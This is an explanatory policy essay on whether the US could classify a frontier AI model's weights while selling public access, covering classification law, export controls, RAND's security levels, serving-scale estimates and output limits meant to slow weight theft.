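# Can an AI model be classified and still serve the public?

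## What it would mean to classify a model that the public uses

Classified information is material that a government keeps secret under formal rules because its disclosure could damage national security. Military plans, weapon systems and intelligence sources are familiar examples. Some people now want governments to treat the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models in a similar way. By the time of AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the secret program that built the atomic bomb, were coming from both Washington and Silicon Valley. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do all the mental work that people do.)

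But the companies that build these models sell access to them on a very large scale. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, said in December 2026 that it had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). In February, ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users.

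US policy tries to protect AI models and support commerce at the same time. In June 2026 a presidential memo directed national security agencies to guard frontier models (the most capable of their time) and the data centers that run them from foreign adversaries, and also called for deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Guarding a model is less strict than classifying it, which brings specific rules about people, buildings, networks and copies. Those rules were developed for documents and equipment that the public never used.

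### How companies make, run and copy a model

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. To train the network, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After the first stage, developers refine the network with further examples and feedback on its answers.

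The money spent on training a model goes into producing one set of numbers, called weights. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that studied how to protect weights from theft, estimated that a leading model's weights filled terabytes of storage, an amount that fits on a few disks. A thief who has the weights can skip the training but still needs chips to run the model. RAND estimated that running it costs under half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the network's parts fit together, which an expert might work out from the weights. Some of the maker's safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, are separate software, so a stolen copy runs without them.

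Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to answer users' requests. A customer's question goes to a data center, where chips hold the model's weights in memory. The model computes an answer, which goes back to the customer, while the weights stay in the data center. Each running copy of the weights, called a replica, usually occupies the chips of one or more servers, and a popular service runs many replicas at once. A company can also publish its weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model, and RAND left these models out of its study because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

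Rivals can gain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones, and warn that distillation can spread advanced abilities even when the teacher's weights stay private. Because the student needs an existing teacher, distillation helps followers catch up but cannot by itself put them ahead of the leader.

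### What classified status requires

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic US rules and defines three levels of classification by the harm that officials expect from disclosure. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage to national security, disclosing Secret information could cause serious damage, and disclosing Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". People may see classified material only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and their work requires the material, a condition known as "need to know". A cleared engineer who works on billing would therefore not be entitled to see a classified model's weights.

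Classification restricts where material can be kept and used, as well as who can see it. US federal regulations (eCFR) require contractors to keep classified material in approved containers, vaults or specially built storage areas. For highly classified work, defense organizations use sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. AI Frontiers describes these as sealed buildings with thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers that have no connection to outside networks. People cannot bring phones, USB drives or even fitness trackers into some parts of them.

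Agencies must limit copying of classified information to the minimum that operations require, and every copy falls under the same controls as the original, according to the eCFR. If officials applied these rules to a model in public service, every replica would be a classified copy. Every data center that hosted one would need approved construction and networks, and every technician able to read the chips' memory would need a clearance and a reason to be there. The rule sets no maximum number of copies, and on a generous reading, "operational requirements" could cover as many replicas as customers need. The obstacle would then be the cost and difficulty of protecting each one.

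A classified model's answers might also count as classified. Under the Obama administration's order, people who reproduce, extract or summarize classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. A model computes every answer from its weights, so a strict official might treat each answer as an extract, which nobody could then show to an uncleared customer. Before anyone could offer a classified model to the public, officials would therefore have to decide that its weights are classified but its ordinary answers are not. The natural place to record that decision is a classification guide, the document in which an agency specifies what its staff must mark as classified and at what level. Whether the government could apply these rules to a private company's weights at all is a legal question.

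### Weights, methods and abilities

A government that wants to keep a model secret could be trying to hide its weights, the methods that produced them, or the finished model's abilities. Proposals often don't distinguish between these, though some are much harder to hide than others.

The weights are the most promising part of a model to keep secret. RAND focused on them partly because they combine the results of all the computing, data and research that went into training, and partly because protecting them looked feasible. The file is so large that security staff have a fair chance of noticing an unauthorized copy, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. They can send the model requests through software that returns only its answers.

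Methods leak more easily. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it, including the researchers who look for improvements and the engineers who make the model run efficiently. Much training data comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so the company never had sole control of it. Developers already guard much of this knowledge as trade secrets, and Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders know little about how companies build most advanced models. Under classification, the government would decide who may have this knowledge, and a leak could bring criminal penalties.

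A model's abilities are what it can do for its user, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a chemistry problem. A public service can keep the weights and methods secret, but it shows the abilities to every customer, and a foreign intelligence service can open an account like anyone else. A rival can then learn which tasks the model can do and measure how well it does them. A government that mainly fears theft of the weights may find this tolerable. But keeping the weights secret does not stop an adversary from using a particular ability or learning that it exists.

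Public access also makes the weights and methods somewhat harder to keep secret. Besides distillation, AI Frontiers mentions researchers who recovered whole portions of an OpenAI model just by querying it.

### Four possible arrangements

The most complete form of secrecy is to offer no public service. People with security clearances would build and use the model inside closed sites like Los Alamos, the New Mexico town where the Manhattan Project housed its scientists. The model's weights, its abilities and the methods used to build it could all stay secret, at least for a time. The public would benefit only indirectly, through whatever the government chose to do with the model, and the developer would need funding from somewhere other than customers.

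A second possibility is to keep the weights secret behind a public service. Every copy would stay in guarded data centers, and only questions and answers would pass in and out. This is the only arrangement in which the same model is both classified and sold to the public, and it is the most technically demanding. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights through the connection. Nevo compared this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, but AI developers have no comparable record.

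Under a split release, the strongest model stays secret while the public gets an older, smaller or restricted version. Customers still get a useful product, and only the abilities it lacks stay hidden. How much this protects depends on how long the secret model stays ahead of those built by competitors at home and abroad, which keep improving.

The remaining arrangement copies a commercial model into secret government networks. The government keeps secret the questions its staff ask, the documents they supply, and any version they train further on classified data. This is the easiest of the four arrangements to combine with public service because the original weights need not be a state secret, but for the same reason it does nothing to keep the commercial model's abilities from an adversary.

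### RAND's five security levels

Secret weights are only as safe as the systems that hold them. RAND, after interviews with about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, defined five levels of protection according to the attackers that each should stop:

- Security Level 1 (SL1): amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who scatter crude attacks without choosing a target.
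- Security Level 2 (SL2): most professional hackers who look for easy opportunities and put only moderate effort into any one victim.
- Security Level 3 (SL3): cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- Security Level 4 (SL4): most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year.
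- Security Level 5 (SL5): most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states, which mount only a handful of them.

These levels describe security and have no legal force. A company could reach a high level without any of its files being classified, and officials could classify weights stored on a poorly defended server. The two systems overlap at SL5, where RAND's list of measures includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material in SCIFs.

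RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 benchmark requires the weights to stay on a completely isolated network "except for production use". Serving the public is production use, so it falls under that exception. RAND called for more research on how to support models in production at SL5, and later designs for data centers and chips aim to do this.

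RAND's experts also disagreed deeply about the upper levels, though they largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand most such operations, so it is better to treat SL5 as a reasoned target than as a guarantee.

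### Why secrecy and public service pull apart

A model is easiest to keep secret when there are few copies of it in few places. A service with more than a billion weekly users needs many copies at many sites, and each additional site adds doors, cables, machines and staff to watch. RAND's SL5 measures also require hardware and software to come from the developer itself or extremely reliable suppliers, which makes it hard to buy equipment quickly and in bulk.

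Staffing is a similar problem. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with authorized access to the weights must be cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A standard government background check can take months or years. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and suggests that many of the people a secret project would want might never pass. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, expected engineers to choose a startup over a posting in rural North Dakota. Nevo replies that most work in an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply to small groups. That is persuasive for research staff, but a worldwide service also needs people to install and repair servers, and their number grows with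 the number of replicas.

Commercial developers continually update their models after release, collecting feedback, correcting faults and training the model further, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Under SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. RAND gives the example of a rule against connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in production. An intelligence agency might accept a day without its model, but this would be much harder for a company whose customers have built their own products on the service.

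Customers expect an answer at any hour from any place, and RAND says this constant online availability limits how far a commercial developer can isolate a model. One possible defense against theft is a cap on how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly over it. Supporters thought it was a very useful barrier that legitimate users would hardly notice, while opponents thought it was ineffective and would ruin normal use. The dispute matters more when the audience is large, because a service that answers 1.2 billion people a week sends out a great deal of data, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights among the answers.

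## Which laws could make a private company's weights secret

No US law gives officials a general power to classify what a private company has made with its own money. Several narrower powers exist, but they depend on facts such as who owns the weights, whether the weights contain nuclear weapons data, or whether the company has applied for a patent, which have little to do with how dangerous the model is. For a model already on sale, export controls are the closest to a workable option, but they restrict the weights without classifying them.

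### Who owns the information

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, confirmed in August 2026 that Executive Order 13526 still sets the rules (ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*). Under the order, formally titled *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

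- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information belongs to one of the order's listed categories.
- The official can describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security.

A frontier model would meet most of these conditions. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an official could easily describe the harm from a model that finds flaws in software. Training on public data would not rule out classification, because officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the whole reveals a connection that the separate items do not.

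A privately funded model does not meet the order's ownership condition, because the company produced the weights for itself and keeps them on its own or rented servers. The order also includes this condition in its definition of "information", so purely private knowledge falls outside the order. "Control" is the loosest of the terms, and the order does not define it. A government lawyer might argue that an agency controls a model it regulates, but where the order discusses contractors' records, control comes from the terms of a contract, license, certificate or grant.

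The "need to know" condition is hard to apply to a model that is both classified and on sale, because Executive Order 13526 recognizes such a need only for work on "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer who keeps a commercial chatbot running is not obviously doing that kind of work. Officials would have to treat the public service as government work, or the president would have to change the definition.

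### Making the company a contractor

A contract can remove the ownership problem. If an agency pays for a model, the company produces it for the government. A company could also sell existing weights to an agency or sign over control of them. Contractors who create information they think needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order's penalties apply to contractors but not to a company with no government ties.

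A contract can make the weights secret only if the company agrees to it. The company would have to accept clearances, approved buildings and limits on copying for a product that may already have millions of users. It could instead offer the government a separate version and leave the commercial weights out of the contract. The contract would not bind outsiders who had already received the weights lawfully, unless their own contracts allowed the company to recall the weights.

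### Nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 can make information secret no matter who owns it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that certain information about nuclear weapons, called restricted data, is classified from the moment anyone creates it, a rule known as "born secret". In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. People who communicate restricted data can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone about to break the law.

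Zhang and Henderson think a model that produced instructions for a nuclear weapon might well be communicating restricted data, even if it had pieced them together from public sources. It is less clear whether the weights themselves would be restricted data. In their view, an open-weight model might be born secret if users could retrieve nuclear secrets from it, because filtering is extremely difficult once the weights are public. A company can filter a closed model's answers, and if the filter works, perhaps only the blocked answers are secret and the weights are not.

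This is the only existing power that might let the government classify private weights without the company's consent. But it covers only nuclear information, so it wouldn't apply to a model that worried officials because of its skill at hacking. A company could also respond to the charge by improving its filters. If a court decided that a model's weights were born secret, they would have been secret since the training run that put the information there, possibly months before anyone noticed. The company might say it didn't know, but Zhang and Henderson suggest that its own public warnings about nuclear risks could count against it.

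Only one court has squarely considered the born-secret rule. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland prepared an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how to build a hydrogen bomb. He had worked from public information and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The department sued, arguing that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal district judge accepted this argument, with some apprehension, and issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

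The injunction did not keep the material secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing it, and the government dropped its case. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The government's theory would fit AI quite well, since a model also combines scattered public facts. But the outcome shows that an order against one publisher achieves little when someone else has the same information.

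### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that tracks government secrecy. Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen applications and send sensitive ones to defense agencies. If an agency head judges that publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order, as the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly.

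In the latest count, for fiscal year 2025, 6,543 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the patent attorney Steve Hansen (Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*). Eighteen of that year's new orders applied to private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* records 6,471 orders in effect a year earlier, when none of the 356 new orders applied to a private inventor. Most orders apply to inventions by the government or its contractors, though some academic cryptographers received them in the 1970s.

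An inventor who breaks a secrecy order risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Nestor (2026) writes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the list of topics that trigger a review is itself classified. The last version the public can read, from 1971, included inflatable boats. Inventors can claim compensation, but a 1980 congressional report called that right "more illusory than real". Hansen explains that inventors struggle to prove what an invention would have earned if they never got to sell it. A company with a model already on sale would at least have revenue figures to use as evidence.

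The Act is poorly suited to weights mainly because its process starts with a patent application. An applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and a company that relies on keeping its weights secret has little reason to do that. Officials might issue a secrecy order on an application for a new training method, but the order would not by itself classify a finished model. The information may also already be public by the time officials see it. Nestor argues that a 2013 change to patent law weakened the Act by letting inventors disclose more before they file.

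### Export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive an item without classifying it. An engineer in California could work on export-controlled weights without a security clearance or a secure room, and the company could keep serving American customers. Classification restricts access at home as well as abroad. The USPTO uses both approaches in its secrecy orders. One type lets inventors use technical data as widely as possible while preventing disclosures that would be unlawful exports, and another requires them to treat the data as classified material.

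In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put export controls on the weights of certain closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before anyone could see how well such controls worked. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected a replacement and considered models with advanced cyber abilities strong candidates for control. In June 2026, without waiting for a replacement, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend access to its most advanced models.

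When a customer in Brazil uses a model that runs in Texas, the answers cross the border but the weights stay where they are. An export control on weights alone would therefore let the company keep most of its foreign customers, as long as it served them from approved places. To keep a model's abilities from foreigners, officials would also have to restrict access to the service, which would cost the company much more.

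Paul, Weiss, another law firm, warned after the Anthropic action that measures taken after release will not always succeed, particularly for open-source models or where outsiders already know the weights. An export control also would not stop the company from giving the weights to a careless American partner, unless officials added security conditions.

### Emergency powers and Congress

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct materials, services and facilities toward national defense. The Biden administration used it to require information from AI developers. Mark and Scher doubt that it could support secrecy, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies and a secrecy order would restrict access. They think a generous reading might allow the president to make cloud companies put government-approved customers first or refuse others, but not to classify research or stop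 the release of weights.

Courts would probably also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to act before the government could regulate models' abilities broadly. Congress could, for instance, extend something like the born-secret rule to certain AI models. That would solve the ownership problem, but lawmakers would have to define which models the rule covered, and developers could still challenge it on free speech grounds.

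### What the June 2026 documents classify

President Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI and national security in June 2026. Neither document's public text classifies a company's weights.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers as they see fit. The government can thus keep its tests secret while a company sells the tested model.

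A developer whose model qualifies takes on no duty of secrecy. Under Order 14409's voluntary framework, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order requires appropriate protection for the developer's confidential material and intellectual property during this review. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that agencies had yet to work out details including how to handle weights and trade secrets. The order also states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

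The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) deals more directly with theft, but it too relies on companies' consent. It gives agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI, including against distillation. The government may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, collaborate on security research and improve data center security.

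NSPM-11 also orders agencies to speed up purchasing so that national security staff have models as good as those available to the public. This assumes that leading models will be on public sale. With limited exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, which gives the government some leverage. But those policies cover matters such as reliability, lawful use and whether a supplier could switch off a military system, and none requires a company to keep its weights secret.

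The memorandum also calls for a classified annex within 90 days. The annex might cover how agencies should protect their own copies of models. It is unlikely to let them classify weights that the government neither owns nor controls, because agencies must carry out the memorandum within existing law.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, so courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher take their test for overcoming that presumption from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing classified defense research. Under that test, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software,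 let alone model weights, counts as speech.

Mark and Scher think weights are probably not protected speech, because engineers do not discuss trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine without conveying an idea to a reader. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer reads. In a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court declined to treat object code as protected speech, though that decision is not binding precedent. Training algorithms are different because people write, read and argue about them. On this view, the government would find it harder to defend in court the classification of a company's methods than of its weights.

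The opposing argument is that a model's whole function is expressive. Nobody can easily separate the part of a language model that does the work from the part that produces the words, whereas an architect can separate a skyscraper's elevator shafts from its appearance. Courts have also accepted that computer code can be both functional and expressive. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections. The protections Mark and Scher list for licensing in general are clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Executive Order 13526 offers a company much less, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

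Even if weights are speech, the government might win. Courts have often upheld restrictions aimed at what software does. In 2008 a district court let the government prosecute an engineer accused of unlawfully exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, despite the engineer's argument that code is speech.

The free speech objection to keeping a closed model's weights secret seems fairly weak, because the company does not want to publish them. The objection is stronger for a developer that plans an open-weight release or a researcher with a paper to publish. It would also be stronger if the government shut down the service, since Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people create with a model as their own protected speech.

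### If the government wanted the weights secret tomorrow

Suppose a company has trained a model with private money and started selling access to it. The company has no government contract for the model and has filed no patent application, and nobody has found nuclear secrets in the model. Officials then decide that the weights must be secret.

Officials cannot classify the weights on their own, because the government does not own or control them. The Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act do not apply on these facts. The quickest way to actually classify the weights is a contract in which the company sells them to the government or gives it control of them. An official with the right authority could then classify them at once. But the rules on clearances and approved buildings would then cover every replica, so a company that had not prepared would have to suspend the service. The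 parties could delay classification while the company moved its replicas, but then the weights would not be secret the next day.

If the company refuses, export controls are the government's most practical way to compel it. The Commerce Department could restrict transfers of the weights abroad, and perhaps foreign access to the service, while American customers kept using the model. The weights would stay unclassified. Anything stricter would require a new law, which Congress could not realistically pass in a day.

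What happens to copies already abroad depends on who holds them. If the company runs replicas in its own foreign data centers, it can delete them or bring them home, and US officials can pressure it to do so. If it has licensed the weights to a foreign firm, recovery depends on the license and the other country's courts. If the weights are on public websites or a foreign intelligence service has them, no American order can bring them back.

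Executive Order 13526 lets officials reclassify information after the government has declassified and released it, but only if they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention. An unauthorized leak, however, does not automatically end classification. If a company had agreed to classify its model and a foreign state then stole a copy, the company's staff would still have to treat the weights as secret even though the thief could use them freely.

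## How many copies and how much output public service requires

How hard a classified model in public use would be to guard depends largely on how many copies the service needs and how much text leaves the guarded sites. Companies seldom publish either figure for a single model, but a worked example gives a rough idea.

### The number of copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. The example rests on these assumptions:

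- The model has one trillion weights and stores each in one byte, so the file takes up one terabyte (TB).
- Every day 500 million people use the model, and each receives 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words.
- One server holds the whole model and writes 10,000 tokens a second, shared among everyone it is serving at that moment.

Together the users receive one trillion tokens a day. A server at full load generates 864 million a day, so the service needs about 1,160 servers, each with its own copy of the weights.

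The server's speed is the least certain assumption, because it varies with the chips, the model and the length of the conversations. The service would need about 5,800 servers at 2,000 tokens a second per server, or about 230 at 50,000.

A real service needs more than the 1,160 servers calculated for full load. If the busiest hour brings twice the average traffic, it needs about 2,300. Servers also have to read users' prompts, which may include long documents or whole programs. Thompson (2026), an analyst who tracks the output of AI companies, assumes that models read three tokens for each one they write. On the price list in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), a token read costs one-sixth as much as a token written. If prices reflect the work involved, reading prompts increases the work by about half, which brings the total to about 3,500 servers.

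Many models also write long reasoning that users never see. Thompson estimates that this results in 10 to 40 times more tokens per question. If the example model wrote ten tokens for every one that reached a user, it would need 11,600 servers to write them, before allowing for peak demand or processing prompts. Agents, which use a model to carry out long tasks, need even more servers because they generate tens of thousands of tokens where a simple chat took hundreds.

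A government could in principle put every classified copy in the example inside one guarded site. With eight chips to a server, 3,500 servers hold 28,000 chips. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes frontier systems as running on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Checking the example against real traffic

The number of users is realistic for the largest services. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models reached more than one billion active users, and Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users by October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

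Token counts are harder to compare, because companies usually report all the tokens their models process, including prompts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* reported that in October 2025 OpenAI was processing 6 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect their own software to its models. Google was processing about 22 billion a minute for similar customers in July 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By October it was processing nearly 32 billion a minute, or 46 trillion a day. If a quarter of those tokens were output, as Thompson's ratio implies, Google's models were writing more than 11 trillion tokens a day for these customers alone.

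Other estimates vary widely. Thompson's *Output per frontier AI model* (2026) quotes a remark from December 2025 that one AI company might be generating about 10 trillion tokens a day. At the low end, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues guess in the blog post *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, which is roughly 250 billion tokens. Company totals cover several models, so one trillion tokens a day is a reasonable figure for one popular model. That may soon be too low, because Google's traffic from connected software more than quadrupled in a year.

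The assumed file size is probably too small. A commenter on the blog post cited Elon Musk's figures of three trillion weights for Grok 4 and six trillion for Grok 5. A bigger file takes longer to steal, but each copy also needs more chips.

### Four times the size of the weights, every day

A token of English text is about four bytes, so the example service sends out 4 TB a day. A thief who could replace all the answers with pieces of the weights would have the full set of weights in six hours.

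That is a problem for one of the more promising defenses against theft. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, starts from the fact that weights are far larger than most secrets. A developer could keep and use the protected weights only in a weight enclave, an isolated part of a data center. A hardware-enforced outbound limit, the cap on outgoing data that divided RAND's experts, would slow down even a thief who controlled every computer inside. Prompts would not count toward the limit because they travel inward. A draft standard for SL5 includes such a limit.

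If the developer wants 1 TB to take a year to leave, it must limit output to about 32 kilobytes, or 8,000 tokens, a second, which is less than a single server produces in the example. That would serve about 340,000 of the 500 million users. The full service's output is nearly 1,500 times the limit.

The developer can't get around this by adding enclaves, because they all hold the same weights. With 100 enclaves, each under its own one-year limit, a thief inside all of them could take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in less than four days. To keep the limit at a year, the developer would have to divide the 32 kilobytes among all the enclaves. Redwood Research suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that stolen pieces are harder to fit together. This would hinder the thief, but the enclaves' limits would still depend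 on one another.

Compression can greatly reduce the volume of data leaving the enclave. The developer can place the same small, less sensitive model inside and outside the enclave. The small model predicts each answer, and the enclave sends only the data needed to correct the predictions. The table applies the compression rates measured in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) to the example. Those rates are relative to sending the number that identifies each token in a vocabulary. Each number takes about two bytes, so sending the numbers instead of text already halves the volume.

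| How the answers leave | Data per day | Time for 1 TB to leave at that rate | Daily users who fit under a one-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4 TB | 6 hours | 0.34 million |
| Token numbers | 2.1 TB | 12 hours | 0.66 million |
| Compressed with a general small model | 370 GB | 2.7 days | 3.7 million |
| Compressed with a small model tuned to the topic | 190 GB | 5 days | 7.3 million |
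| Shortened by the strong model, then compressed | 62 GB | 16 days | 22 million |

Even the last method sends out about 23 times the limit, and its rate comes from mathematics and coding problems, not ordinary conversation. A more extreme method, which sends only yes-or-no answers to a small model's questions, would come close to the limit but often fails to pass on what the strong model knows.

Restricting the model to paying customers would not bring output under the limit either. With 100 million users at the same rate of use, output would be about 290 times the limit in plain text and 14 times the limit with the tuned small model. Images would add to this, since a one-megabyte picture is as large as 250,000 tokens of text.

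*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how attackers could compress the weights before sending them. An output limit based on the full file size would therefore be too high.

But a thief could rarely use the whole connection. A commenter on the blog post about text compression asked whether people wouldn't notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A thief who hid data in only 1% of the example's plain text would need 25 days to send 1 TB. Rinberg and colleagues therefore see the limit as a way to give monitoring staff time to respond.

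An outbound limit has to leave room for busy hours. If it allows twice the average traffic, 4 TB of capacity goes unused each day, and a thief could use it without delaying any customers. Someone would have to notice the extra traffic and stop it within hours. For a mass-market service, the limit is therefore useful only with fast detection, and it cannot guarantee a year's protection.

In 2024, Redwood Research gave the idea only about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing theft by anyone who did not get past the building's physical security. It also reasoned that the strongest model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it had weights, but the example model does that in one day.

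### Why a small staff fits under the limit

*Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that about 20 AI safety researchers, using models and coding agents, account for 5 gigabytes of outgoing data a week. A one-year limit in the example allows 19 gigabytes a week, enough for nearly 80 such researchers without compression.

Some employees use far more. Thompson cites a report that one OpenAI employee used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. If a quarter of those were output, that employee's agents wrote about 20 gigabytes of text a day, seven times the limit for everyone combined.

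Most of that text never has to leave the protected area, though. Redwood Research proposes giving staff computers next to the servers, inside a second protected zone. An agent could write, test and discard thousands of versions of a program there, and only the finished version would cross the outer boundary. This arrangement could cover most of a laboratory's own use, since OpenAI reports that agents account for 99.8% of the output tokens its staff generate each week.

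Members of the public need the model's answers on phones and office computers outside the enclave. Redwood Research suggests subsidizing heavy outside users to work in the protected zone, which might suit a few research groups but not a large company with offices around the world. Thompson also cites a report that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models in 30 days. If a quarter of those tokens were output, Meta received about 2 TB of text a day, twice the size of the example model.

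### Where companies run their models

A single site could hold all the copies in the example, but companies spread copies of their models across their own data centers, rented ones and sites abroad. Google uses its own computing infrastructure for Gemini and also sells access to it. OpenAI says it can "own, partner, or buy" capacity, depending on what serves customers and makes economic sense.

A company that rents chips doesn't control the machines that hold its weights. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral run models on chips in other companies' data centers. The developer manages the software, while a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns the servers and the network between them. Training usually happens in a few tightly managed clusters. To serve the public, the developer copies the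 finished weights to many more machines, where they stay in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs.

Several groups of people can get near those copies. The cloud provider's technicians can touch the servers, and other customers may have machines on the same network or even on the same fast links between chips. IAPS also warns that suppliers could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. It notes that responsibility for stopping such attacks is often split among several companies. If the weights were classified, officials would have to clear the technicians and move other customers off the shared equipment. This would be much easier for a developer that owned its building than for one that rented space in dozens.

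Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that companies serve users from nearby data centers because this shortens delays and lowers the cost of carrying data. Some countries also offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies. But data centers abroad are subject to the host country's laws, which may let its government make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Even close allies' rules may conflict with US interests. The buildings can also become military targets. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East.

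A developer could bring all copies of its model back to the United States and still answer foreign customers. Someone reading a chat might not mind waiting an extra fraction of a second, but the delay would add up for an agent that calls the model hundreds of times. Losing computing capacity would probably be a bigger problem. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google lacked the computing capacity to meet demand, and a rule that excluded foreign or shared sites would leave developers with fewer places to run their models. They might also lose customers in countries whose laws require companies to store data domestically.

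## Secure data centers and chips designed to serve a protected model

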